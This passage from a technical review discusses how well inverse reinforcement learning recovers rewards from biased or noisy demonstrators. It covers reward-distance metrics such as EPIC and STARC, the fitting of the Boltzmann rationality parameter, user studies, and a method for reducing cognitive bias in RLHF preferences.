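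Cognitive modellers also choose carefully which parameter values to simulate. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* generated 120 data sets from each of two models, drawing parameters from the middle 90% of the values fitted to real participants. The fitting procedure identified the correct model for 104 of the 120 data sets from one model and 101 of the 120 from the other. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, a study of discounting models, drew 100 combinations of parameters from fits to real people and had each simulated person repeat the original experiment 100 times. Sampling whole combinations preserved the way the parameters vary together in people. By contrast, Chan and colleagues found the strengths at which biases were most informative, such as ω = 3.16 and n = 0.1, by sweeping over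 possible values, without estimating where people fall in that range.

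## How can one tell whether the reward was recovered?

In Chan and colleagues' simulated motorway merge, the observer learned most from the 3-step driver when scored by log loss and cosine similarity, but most from the 5-step driver when scored by return. Whether an observer has recovered a reward therefore depends partly on the measure. Most measures also need a true reward for comparison, which is hard to obtain when the demonstrator is a person.

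### Comparing an inferred reward with a known one

The most direct measure, the distance between the true and inferred reward values, is misleading, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a distant reward function that leads to the same decisions. A reward function with very small values is close to its negative, although the two rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Cosine similarity avoids both problems because it ignores scale, but it is still affected by potential shaping. For example, the two equivalent rewards at the fork (2.36 for the first step, or 4 on arrival) can be written as (2.36, 0) and (0, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0, as one would expect for unrelated rewards.

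Posterior log loss scores the observer's confidence as well as its best guess. It requires a list of candidate rewards that includes the true one, and it depends on how well the observer tells those rewards apart, even when the differences may not affect which action is best. In Chan and colleagues' one-state example, only the Boltzmann demonstrator reveals the size of θ. But the same action is best for every θ, so a machine that had to act in that environment would do equally well after watching the rational demonstrator. The size of θ would matter only if the machine had to trade that reward off against something else. Log loss also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. An observer that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1 gets the same score whether it puts the other 0.9 on a slightly larger reward or on the opposite one.

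Return is closer to what a user of the system cares about. To measure it, one trains a policy on the inferred reward and scores that policy by the true reward, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the rollout method. A low score can mean that the training failed even though the inferred reward was right. Shah and colleagues avoided that problem by planning optimally in small mazes.

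A high score can mislead too. Suppose entering states A, B and C is worth 2, 1 and 0, and the observer infers 2, 0 and 1. A machine that acts on the inferred reward goes to A and earns the maximum reward. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. The maze scores in the previous section have this weakness, since a planner can collect most of the reward by finding the best square.

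Gleave and colleagues found a large error of this kind in a task where a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They tested adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function and a policy together. The two policies from this training had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. When they trained new policies from scratch on the inferred rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The inferred rewards were reasonable along the paths that the original policies took, but wrong elsewhere.

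To avoid training a policy at all, they proposed a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. The extra terms cancel any shaping. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for a reward and its negative. In the example with three states, if the transitions enter each state equally often, standardising only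 subtracts the mean. That leaves 1, 0, −1 for the true reward and 1, −1, 0 for the inferred one. The correlation and the distance are both 0.5, although the rollout method found no fault.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by acting on the inferred reward goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, even in environments with different transition rules. The proof assumes that the transitions used to compute the distance include those that the resulting policies make. To show what happens when this assumption fails, they built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one everywhere except for a larger reward at a spot on the wrong side of the wall. Random movement rarely reached that spot, so the EPIC distance computed from it was 0.017, lower than for any learned reward. Adding an expert's movements, which often lead around the wall, raised the distance to 0.397. Policies trained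 on Mirage had a return of −30.4.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss of return, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst attainable returns. Their STARC metrics do guarantee this, and they are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, the correlation with lost return was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric built with the same norm.

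STARC metrics depend on the transition rules, so a researcher has to specify where the machine will use the reward. Estimates from samples can also be far off. In a simulated reaching task, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it, although the real distance is 0. The negative of the true reward had an estimated distance of 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the two correctly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) keeps the requirement that shaped versions of a reward should count as the same.

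All of these distances would detect that an observer had inferred the negative of the true reward, but only if the true reward were known. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely is outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that a reward is more likely to be right if many methods arrive at it. For biased demonstrators, such agreement is weak evidence unless the methods assume different planners, because methods that all assume Boltzmann noise, for example, could agree on the same wrong reward.

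### Good predictions from a worthless reward

A held-out prediction test measures different things depending on which data the researcher holds out. Holding out further choices by the same person in the same task shows whether a model has overfit to chance variation. Models with very different rewards can both pass this test, as the far-sighted planner with R = 1 and the short-sighted planner with R = 4 do at the fork.

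A new task for the same person is a harder test. If the fork moves to three steps from the far reward, the far-sighted planner with R = 1 still makes the near choice 79% of the time, while the short-sighted one with R = 4 almost never does. Holding out a whole person instead tests whether people share a bias. A model that was right about the people it was fitted to can still fail that test because the new person has a different bias.

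Shah and colleagues ran a new-task test alongside their measure of recovered reward. They kept the rewards in each maze, moved the walls, and counted how often the inferred planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's action. These are the results for the noise-free optimal demonstrator:

| Observer's method | Actions predicted in new mazes (%) | Share of maximum reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
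| Exact planner | 25.7 | 98.1 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 59.8 | 73.9 |
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 61.3 | 87.3 |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Algorithm 2 (joint training from an optimal start) | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4 | 2.6 |

For one demonstrator, joint training without the optimal start was the best predictor but recovered almost none of the reward, while the worst predictor recovered almost all of it. Joint training without the optimal start was also the best predictor for each of the other eleven demonstrators.

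Both the highest and lowest accuracies should be read with some caution. Shah and colleagues note that a square often has several optimal actions, which makes high accuracy hard to reach. A network trained on policies can learn how a demonstrator chooses among equally good moves, but the exact planner has no trained part and so can't learn this. Even so, 25.7% is surprisingly low for a planner with nearly the right reward. Random guessing among the five available actions would give 20%, and a planner that only had to guess between two tied moves would still be right about half the time. Some of the gap may come from the way the smoothed planner makes predictions, so the exact planner's low accuracy is weak evidence about prediction in general.

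All twelve demonstrators have the same result, 2.6% with an error of 3.7 points. This is indistinguishable from zero, so the twelve results amount to the same failure. The underlying accuracies range from 62.4% to 72.8%, so the network did adapt to the individual demonstrators. Perhaps the inferred rewards hardly changed from their starting values while the planner did all the fitting.

The variant that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards gives a cleaner comparison, because it uses the same network with and without the optimal start and its scores do differ between demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 62.8% of actions with the optimal start and 63.0% without it, but the recovered reward was 86.2% with the optimal start and −4.2% without it. The predictions alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer the useful reward.

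Predictive accuracy can still help show which method recovered more of the reward. Between the two networks with frozen planners, one optimal and one Boltzmann, the one that predicted actions better also recovered more of the reward for all twelve demonstrators, though some of the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. Only the reward could adjust to the data in these networks, so a wrong planner lowered both scores. Between Algorithm 1 and the Boltzmann network, the two scores agreed on the better method for eight of the twelve demonstrators. The two scores stopped agreeing altogether when the planner and the rewards were both free to fit the same behaviour.

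Whether prediction improves is a much better guide to the recovered reward than how much it improves. For the noisy naive discounter, the Boltzmann network predicted actions with 3.2 points more accuracy than the optimal network and recovered 25 points more reward. For the noisy overconfident demonstrator, the gains were 3.8 points of accuracy and 77 points of reward. When the optimal demonstrator became noisy, the exact planner's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but its recovered reward collapsed. In a study of people, better prediction by a bias model with few free parameters is therefore some evidence of a better reward, but a small gain in prediction may accompany either a trivial or an enormous improvement in the reward.

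Evans and colleagues give a human example of the gap: a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model in which this person loves smoking will predict very well whether they smoke tomorrow. To distinguish it from a model in which they give in to temptation, a researcher would have to observe a situation where the two predict different behaviour, such as when the person is offered help today that would make smoking harder next month.

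### Where a person's true reward might come from

Chan and colleagues warn that subjects' own accounts of what they want may share the biases in their behaviour. A reward inferred from their other choices may share them too. Someone who overvalues the present may choose a donut at the shop door and, if asked there, say that donuts are better than anything at the café. A method that ignores temptation would match this report perfectly, even though it had inferred the wrong reward.

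The argument is strongest when the same bias affects both the choice and the report, and weaker when the bias lies in a person's beliefs about the world. The graduate student who misjudged how long a paper would take could still say correctly that finishing on time mattered. Self-report should therefore be a better check on a model of overconfidence than on a model of myopia or loss aversion, where the person may weigh rewards in the same distorted way when answering. People may also be unable to say what their reward is, which Gleave and colleagues give as a reason for learning rewards.

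Later choices help show whether the reward was recovered if people correct their mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. They model the learner either as having no regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed behaviour approaches zero over time, or as approaching an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees about the inferred reward for some algorithms, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

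Both models assume that practice brings behaviour closer to what the learner wants. This is plausible for a new driver but less so for the smoker, whose choices don't become a better guide to what they want with repetition. A hyperbolic discounter may plan to wait for $110 but take $100 when the day comes, so the same person's choices conflict over time. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as the real preferences. That assumption is reasonable, but observing more choices could not prove it right, and an experimenter who treats later choices as the truth has to make a similar one.

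With an **instructed goal**, the experimenter tells the subject what earns points, so the target does not have to be inferred. But the subject may also care about effort, speed or safety. Suppose a player leaves behind a coin worth one point because collecting it would take twenty more key presses. If only points count, this is a mistake that a model with a short planning horizon can explain, but it may be the best choice if the player also cares about effort.

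An experimenter who scored recovery against points alone would then favour the wrong explanation. The short-horizon model would score well for recovering the instructed goal, while a model that correctly inferred a dislike of key presses would score lower. The error would show up only in a new task, such as one where the distant coin took no extra effort to reach.

Paying subjects gives them a reason to care about the points, so it should reduce the relative weight of effort and boredom in their choices. It doesn't show how much of that weight remains, and it makes their choices also depend on their attitudes to money and risk.

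None of these sources fully resolves the concern raised by Chan and colleagues, but their weaknesses differ. If points, reports and behaviour in a changed task all support the same reward, a bias would mislead the experimenter only by distorting all three in the same direction. Some biases, such as myopia, may well affect all three. The same reasoning, with the same exception, applies to the grouping of learned rewards.

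Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task, to make their behaviour more informative. The experimenter would then know at least one of the demonstrators' biases but would be no more certain of the true reward, and trained myopia may not resemble natural myopia.

### Observers' judgements of a drawn agent

Another possible standard is what other people infer. Evans and colleagues used it in 2015, assuming that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. Their subjects looked at drawings of an agent's path through a small town with restaurants and judged what the agent wanted. The results compare a model's inferences with human inferences. They do not test whether the model can recover a human demonstrator's reward, because the subjects gave no demonstrations.

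Subjects in the previous section's experiment already had evidence that the agent liked the vegetarian café. A second experiment removed that evidence, and the agent could also hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. Thirty-one subjects wrote explanations for a path like Alice's, which ends at the donut shop, and forty wrote explanations for a path like Beth's, which avoids it. The researchers sorted the explanations into four categories that the model could represent: ignorance of a nearer donut shop, a false belief about the noodle shop, a preference for one donut shop over the other, and time inconsistency.

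The model's three leading categories for each path matched the subjects', and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both. Time inconsistency ranks lower in the model because temptation explains the paths only if the utilities of the café and the donuts fall within a narrow range. An observer who allowed only for time inconsistency would have missed the explanations that people found most natural.

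A third experiment asked 50 subjects about an agent that ate donuts twice and went to the café once. Evans and colleagues report that 54% thought the agent preferred the café, and compare this with the model's probability of 0.59. The agreement is looser than it looks, partly because their interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split. With one yes-or-no answer from each of 50 people, a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The 54% is also a share of subjects, whereas the 0.59 is a degree of belief. If every subject had believed with a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café and had given the likelier answer, all of them would have said it did.

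Observers may also share the demonstrator's biases, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard.

### Separate tests of prediction, accuracy and consistency

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested one model of human choice in three ways, and the evidence from each supports a different claim. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), corrects a side effect of the Boltzmann formula. If two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, Boltzmann gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added next to the right-hand one, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, although the person still has much the same choice. LESS divides the weight of each path ξ by its similarity to all the available paths:

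P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The function s is largest when two paths have the same features and decreases as their features become more different. Three near-copies together therefore get roughly the probability of one path. LESS is a different model of how noise spreads over the options. It contains no systematic planning error, so it is not a bias model in the sense used so far, but studying it involves the same difficulties with measuring success.

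The first test was a user study of prediction, in which participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid in a browser. Bobu and colleagues could tell participants to keep the path short and avoid the obstacle, but people might also have other preferences, such as staying further away from it. They therefore had a control group choose between one good path on the left and one on the right. In that group, 47.5% went left, and the researchers used the ratio of left to right choices in place of the two paths' unknown rewards. A separate group of 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. Using the ratio, Boltzmann predicts that 23% of this group will go left and LESS predicts 47.5%, while the observed figure was 41%.

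The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of a match, so Bobu and colleagues also calculated the furthest the true proportions could plausibly be from each prediction. That distance was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for Boltzmann, where 0 is a perfect match. The calculation assumed that the three right-hand paths were equally attractive, but participants favoured one of them, which neither model predicted. Bobu and colleagues had worried about extra preferences of this kind, and they suspect an unmodelled feature such as distance from the obstacle. LESS predicted this choice better, but the study didn't test whether the reward could be recovered, because it never estimated anyone's reward.

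To test accuracy, they simulated demonstrations from either LESS or Boltzmann for eight known reward functions, with 150 random samples for each, and had an observer infer the reward with either model. On average, the observer gave the true reward a higher probability when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was LESS or Boltzmann. As with Chan and colleagues' correct bias models, this measures how much a mismatch reduces accuracy and cannot show which model fits people. The argument that LESS would recover human rewards better therefore combines the finding that people chose more like LESS in one grid with the finding that LESS works better on simulated demonstrators who choose like LESS.

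The result for one of the eight rewards shows why recovery shouldn't be judged from a single case. The Boltzmann observer did better than the LESS observer on this reward, even though LESS had produced the demonstrations. Most of the sampled paths stayed away from both objects in the grid, but two passed close to the lower one. The LESS observer gave those two paths substantial weight and split its probability between two rewards. The Boltzmann observer gave them little weight because many similar paths existed, and it assigned high probability to one reward, which was correct. Bobu and colleagues point out that if those two paths had instead been the ones with few similar paths, the Boltzmann observer would have assigned high probability to the wrong reward.

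In another simulation, the observer could not see two features that affected similarity, the average horizontal and vertical position of the path. LESS still did better, but Bobu and colleagues advise caution, because a hidden feature that made every path different from the others would make a LESS demonstrator behave almost like a Boltzmann one.

In the third test, twelve people physically guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, with instructions to keep it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Bobu and colleagues considered the true reward unavailable here, so they measured consistency. Both models compare each demonstration with a set of alternative paths, and because the arm has seven joints, the observer can only sample some of the possible paths. The researchers drew ten different sets for each demonstration and measured how much the inferred probabilities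 varied between sets.

On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers with sets of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage on the table task. On the task of protecting one's own body, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 paths. Consistency is useful, but an observer who ignored the demonstration and always kept the prior would be perfectly consistent. The instructions would allow a rough test of accuracy, since an observer who watched someone keep the mug close to the table should at least infer that closeness is good. They would not show how much closeness is worth compared with smooth movement, which is the number a robot would need.

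When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve people's demonstrations for a task, the result reversed, and Boltzmann became the more consistent model when there were few alternative paths. They attribute this to a tendency also seen in the simulation, where unusual demonstrations dominate the Boltzmann model's inference whichever alternatives are sampled. A set of twelve demonstrations is likely to include at least one unusual one. They leave open whether the reward it inferred was also more accurate.

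## Does a bias model still win when the Boltzmann noise level is fitted?

A Boltzmann model requires a value for β. Shah and colleagues in effect used 1, and Chan and colleagues used 10. A bias model can beat a Boltzmann model with a fixed β because it describes the demonstrator's systematic error, because it avoids overestimating the demonstrator's accuracy, or both. Estimating β from data can provide the second benefit without a bias model.

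At the fork, where a demonstrator who sees three steps ahead takes the near reward, lowering β helps a great deal. With β = 0.5, the near choice has a probability of 0.55 if R is 1 and 0.34 if R is 4. The observer therefore gives R = 4 a probability of about 0.38, compared with about 0.001 when β was 5. If R is 4, the log loss falls from 6.7 to 0.97, which is still worse than the prior's 0.69.

| Observer | Log loss if R = 4 | Log loss if R = 1 | Average |
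|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 6.69 | 0.001 | 3.35 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 1.37 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Knows the three-step horizon | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On average, lowering β from 5 to 0.5 closes about 99% of the gap between the Boltzmann observer and the observer that is given the horizon. A researcher who compared only the top and bottom rows would attribute the whole gap to modelling the bias.

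The lower β slows the error but does not remove it. After ten near choices, the observer with β = 0.5 gives R = 4 a probability of 0.007, so its log loss is 4.95 if R is 4.

### What fitting β can repair

To fit β, an experimenter can watch the demonstrator at a fork where R is known. Suppose the demonstrator has a three-step horizon and takes the near reward 99% of the time. If the known R is 1, the demonstrator looks like a very accurate planner, and the best-fitting β is about 12. At a fork where R is really 4, that β gives a log loss of 16.6, much worse than before.

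If the known R is 4, the demonstrator takes the worse option almost every time. The best fit is then β = 0, because a Boltzmann model can't make the worse of two actions more likely than the better one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that the closest such a model can get to consistently suboptimal choices is to make all actions equally likely.

With β = 0, the observer ignores the demonstrator's choices. It loses nothing by doing so at this fork, but at a fork three steps from the far reward it would also ignore the choice that reveals R to an observer that knows the horizon. Fitting β can therefore limit the harm from an unmodelled bias, but it cannot enable the observer to learn about R from the demonstrator's mistakes.

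In theory, a wrong β need not matter if the inferred rewards can be rescaled to compensate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, these probabilities determine only the product of β and the differences in value. An observer who assumes a β ten times too small therefore infers differences ten times too large, but still ranks all behaviour correctly. In the fork, the possible rewards are fixed and can't be rescaled, so a wrong β changes which value of R looks right.

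*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can then be at least 0.5 from the true one on a STARC scale from 0 to 1, however small the mistake in the discount factor. Myopia is often modelled as a wrong discount factor, and the illusion of control as wrong transition probabilities. By this analysis, fitting β corrects a less important parameter than the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

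That is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates may avoid some of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) argues that estimating each demonstrator's noise leaves open whether the reward can be provably recovered. It instead keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator's loss stays within a given bound. At the fork, the near choice has a loss of 1.36 if R is 4. A bound of 1.5 would keep both values of R, but a bound of 1 would wrongly exclude 4, so this observer needs to know how large the demonstrator's loss can be.

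### Default, fitted and exact models in simulation

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (AAAI 2023), measured how much an observer gains from estimating β. They used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigns a value to each colour, and the observer considers 1,000 such functions. These are all scaled to the same overall size, so, as in the fork example, the observer can't make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward.

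The demonstrator can give a demonstration, compare two paths, or use an emergency stop to halt a robot partway along its path. Each kind of feedback is modeled as a Boltzmann choice from a different set of options. For an emergency stop, the options are the possible stopping times t, and the probability of stopping at t is proportional to exp(β · reward collected up to t).

Ghosal and colleagues fit a separate β for each kind, since steering through a grid may be harder than judging two finished paths. In a calibration phase, the demonstrator pursues reward functions that the observer knows. The fitted value is the one that makes this feedback most probable:

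β̂ = argmax over β of Σ log P(feedback | known reward, β)

They used four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. This needs far less calibration data than the 7,000 policies with known rewards that Shah and colleagues gave their Algorithm 1, because there is only one number to learn.

The score is regret, the share of the attainable improvement over random behaviour that a planner loses by optimising the inferred reward. It is 0 if the planner does as well as with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than chance. They compared three observers:

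- *Default* assumes β = 1.
- *Fitted* uses the β from calibration.
- *Oracle* knows the exact model of the demonstrator, including any bias.

With demonstrators who were Boltzmann-rational, Fitted did about as well as Oracle. Default did much worse when the demonstrator was noisier than β = 1, but only slightly worse when the demonstrator was more accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low β. They prove that if the demonstrator makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

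They also argue that the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β when the demonstrator is optimal. This is less convincing, because the proof compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a perfect demonstrator takes the near reward at the fork because R is 1, and the observer also considers R = 0. With β = 5, the choice has a probability of 0.89 under R = 1 and 0.99 under R = 0, so the wrong reward fits better. In their own simulations, too, a β that was too low did not worsen regret but made the estimated colour values less accurate.

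The main test used three biases from Chan and colleagues: myopia (a lower discount factor), a focus on the most intense moment, and optimism or pessimism. The simulated demonstrators chose according to their biased values, with Boltzmann noise of β = 1, the same value that Default assumed. Default therefore modeled the random noise correctly and was wrong only about the bias. Any gain from fitting β must come from treating the bias as additional noise.

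On demonstrations, Fitted had lower regret than Default for myopia and the focus on intense moments. Fitting the noise level did not help with optimism, and regret rose as that bias became stronger. Oracle often did much better than Fitted. On a simulated three-lane road, fitting also helped with myopia and the focus on intense moments. When myopic demonstrators gave comparisons instead of demonstrations, fitting helped substantially at the discount factors where Oracle could recover the reward. With emergency stops, the improvement was small and not significant.

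Ghosal and colleagues report exact regret figures for a demonstrator with two biases at once, moderate myopia and a moderate focus on intense moments. Regret was 0.37 for Default, 0.11 for Fitted and 0.05 for Oracle, the exact bias model. Fitting the noise level alone closed about four-fifths of the gap between Default and Oracle. The remaining 0.06 is smaller than the margin of error on either figure (0.08 and 0.10), so we can't conclude from this test that the exact model was better than the fitted one. The test covers only one combination of biases at one strength.

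The size of the gap also depends on the default β. When Ghosal and colleagues repeated the myopia test, the default observer fell further behind the other two with an assumed β of 5 and came closer to them with 0.5. The gap that Chan and colleagues measured against β = 10 would probably shrink with a fitted value too.

### Why fitting fails for some biases

A β fitted during calibration is useful only if it also suits the reward that the observer wants to infer. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best β for every reward function in their set, assuming unlimited data. It hardly changed between rewards for myopia but varied much more for optimism. The same problem arose at the fork, where the best β was 12 for one known reward and 0 for the other.

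They also measured how closely a Boltzmann policy could match the biased behaviour under each candidate reward. The match was poor under all of them for strong optimism, but almost perfect for extreme myopia (a discount factor of 0.1), where the best β was also stable. Fitted still did worse than Oracle on the myopic behaviour, because almost every candidate reward explained it equally well. A researcher would see an excellent fit and a stable β, with no warning that the reward was poorly determined.

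The noise level also affects which kind of feedback an observer should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback for accurate demonstrators, but comparisons were more informative for noisy ones. They had expected demonstrations to be the most informative because a demonstrator picks from every possible path. But a person who chooses almost at random from many paths usually picks one that reveals little, while the observer can limit a comparison to two revealing paths. An observer with the wrong β may therefore misread feedback and also ask for the wrong kind.

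### Seven people with a known goal

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, on the same kind of grid. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth, and reaching the goal added 250 points. The displayed points served as the true reward, so participants were pursuing an objective they had been given. They earned $20 an hour, with a minimum of $15.

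The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The grid advanced six steps a second, and if a participant pressed no key, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, participants had no time limit and saw how many steps each path spent on each colour.

To test one reward function, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the same person's feedback on the other four. Repeating this for all five gave 35 trials. With demonstrations, the fitted value gave significantly lower regret than β = 1 (p = 0.02). The difference was clearest when the observer could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), and the researchers note that people answered those almost perfectly.

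The 35 trials came from seven people, five each, and trials from the same person are not independent. If the test treated them as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. The controls were also difficult, so many of the mistakes probably came from pressing a key too late, which is close to the random error that β describes. The study is reasonable evidence that a β fitted to one person's feedback on known goals helps with that person's other goals, but it is weaker evidence about planning errors such as myopia.

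Ghosal and colleagues did not test an explicit bias model on these people. They compared only Default and Fitted, since nobody could supply an Oracle. They could have approximated one by also using the 20 demonstrations that calibrated β for each test to fit a planning horizon or a reaction delay. They could then have used the displayed points to check whether this lowered regret further.

### Limited search against fitted noise

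*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) compares a model of limited planning with a Boltzmann model whose noise parameter β is fitted, first on simulated agents and then on people. The limited-planning model assumes that a demonstrator runs a sensible planning procedure but stops early, and it estimates how long the procedure ran.

In simulated mazes with five exits, agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The limited-search model predicted 44% of their moves and the fitted Boltzmann model 20%. A large gap was to be expected, because the agents planned with the same procedure that the limited-search model assumed. The Boltzmann model also seems to have been a weak baseline, since guessing among four directions should be right about 25% of the time. The limited-search model recovered the search depths almost perfectly. Jacob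 and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came from the inferred values of the exits, but they did not report how close those values were to the true ones.

The gap nearly vanished on human data. The data came from almost 47,000 rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. The limited procedure here is the speaker's reasoning about how the listener will understand the words. The models had to infer the target colour from the description. Because the experimenters had assigned the target, this is a small test of whether the models can recover people's goals.

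| Model | Grouped by players' skill (%) | Grouped by difficulty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted β | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| Fitted depth of reasoning | 84.0 | 82.7 |

A model that took every word literally, without reasoning about the listener, got 83.3%, so the game left little room for either model to show an advantage. The fitted depth did reflect skill, since the weakest players looked entirely literal and the stronger ones sometimes reasoned further. For human chess, the limited-search model predicted 44.2% of moves and the baseline 43.8%, but that baseline fitted a different setting of the same search procedure, so this isn't a direct comparison with Boltzmann noise.

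### Lowering β where a bias is likely

Some researchers keep the Boltzmann formula but allow β to vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the state, so that a demonstrator can be more careful in some states than in others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of the reward and sets it high for features the demonstrator has been told to attend to. A β that depends only on the state still can't make a worse action more likely than a better one, so its best value at the fork with R = 4 would again be 0.

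*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by letting β depend on which answer the person chose. The paper studies comparisons between answers, not demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers from a language model, a reward model learns to score answers from these choices, and the language model is then trained to score well. Each preference is modeled as a Boltzmann choice between the two answers, usually with the same β for every comparison.

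Horter and colleagues ask another language model to judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. Their example is a well-known question about Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. If D is the judge's estimate, the comparison gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

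On the larger of the two data sets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 then has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05, so the method nearly deletes the choices that the judge rates as unreliable.

Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators. They took questions written to provoke biases, paired the correct answer with the biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. With a fixed β, the reward model fits these labels best when the biased answer scores higher by ln 3 / β, so changing β changes the size of the gap but never its direction. If β can differ between the two answers, the correct answer scores higher once its β is more than three times that of the biased answer. In the example above, it is 20 times as large.

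The results match this calculation. On 2,900 test prompts, the model trained with varying β answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the model trained with β = 1 and 42.4% for the model before this training. Other fixed values and random values did about as badly as β = 1. Accuracy on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed. On a smaller set with only 21 test questions, accuracy was 49.2% with varying β and 9 to 10% with fixed values. In a variant on this smaller set, the judge's scores could differ between questions but not between the two answers to a question. Accuracy fell to 9.4%, as one would expect if both answers get the same β.

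The improvement depends on how well the judge detects bias. For 21 types of bias, the judge picked out the more biased answer more than 85% of the time, and accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with β = 1. For four types on which the judge was near chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which it was systematically wrong, then reversing its scores there. This correction is possible for questions with known correct answers, like the one about Linda, but there may be no correct answer to check the judge against when annotators disagree about tone or usefulness.

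## What happens when the demonstrators are people playing games?

A game has a goal defined by its rules, much as the question about Linda has a correct answer. A researcher could hide the goal from the observer, let people play, and check whether the observer recovers it. Most studies of human play instead give the observer the goal and try to learn something else from the play, such as how far ahead people plan or what they believe about the game.

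### Mistaken physics in Lunar Lander

A player who keeps crashing a spacecraft may want to land it safely but have the wrong idea of how it moves. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a player as someone who plans well for the wrong physics. The planner uses the player's own beliefs about transitions, T̂, in place of the true rule T:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

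V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

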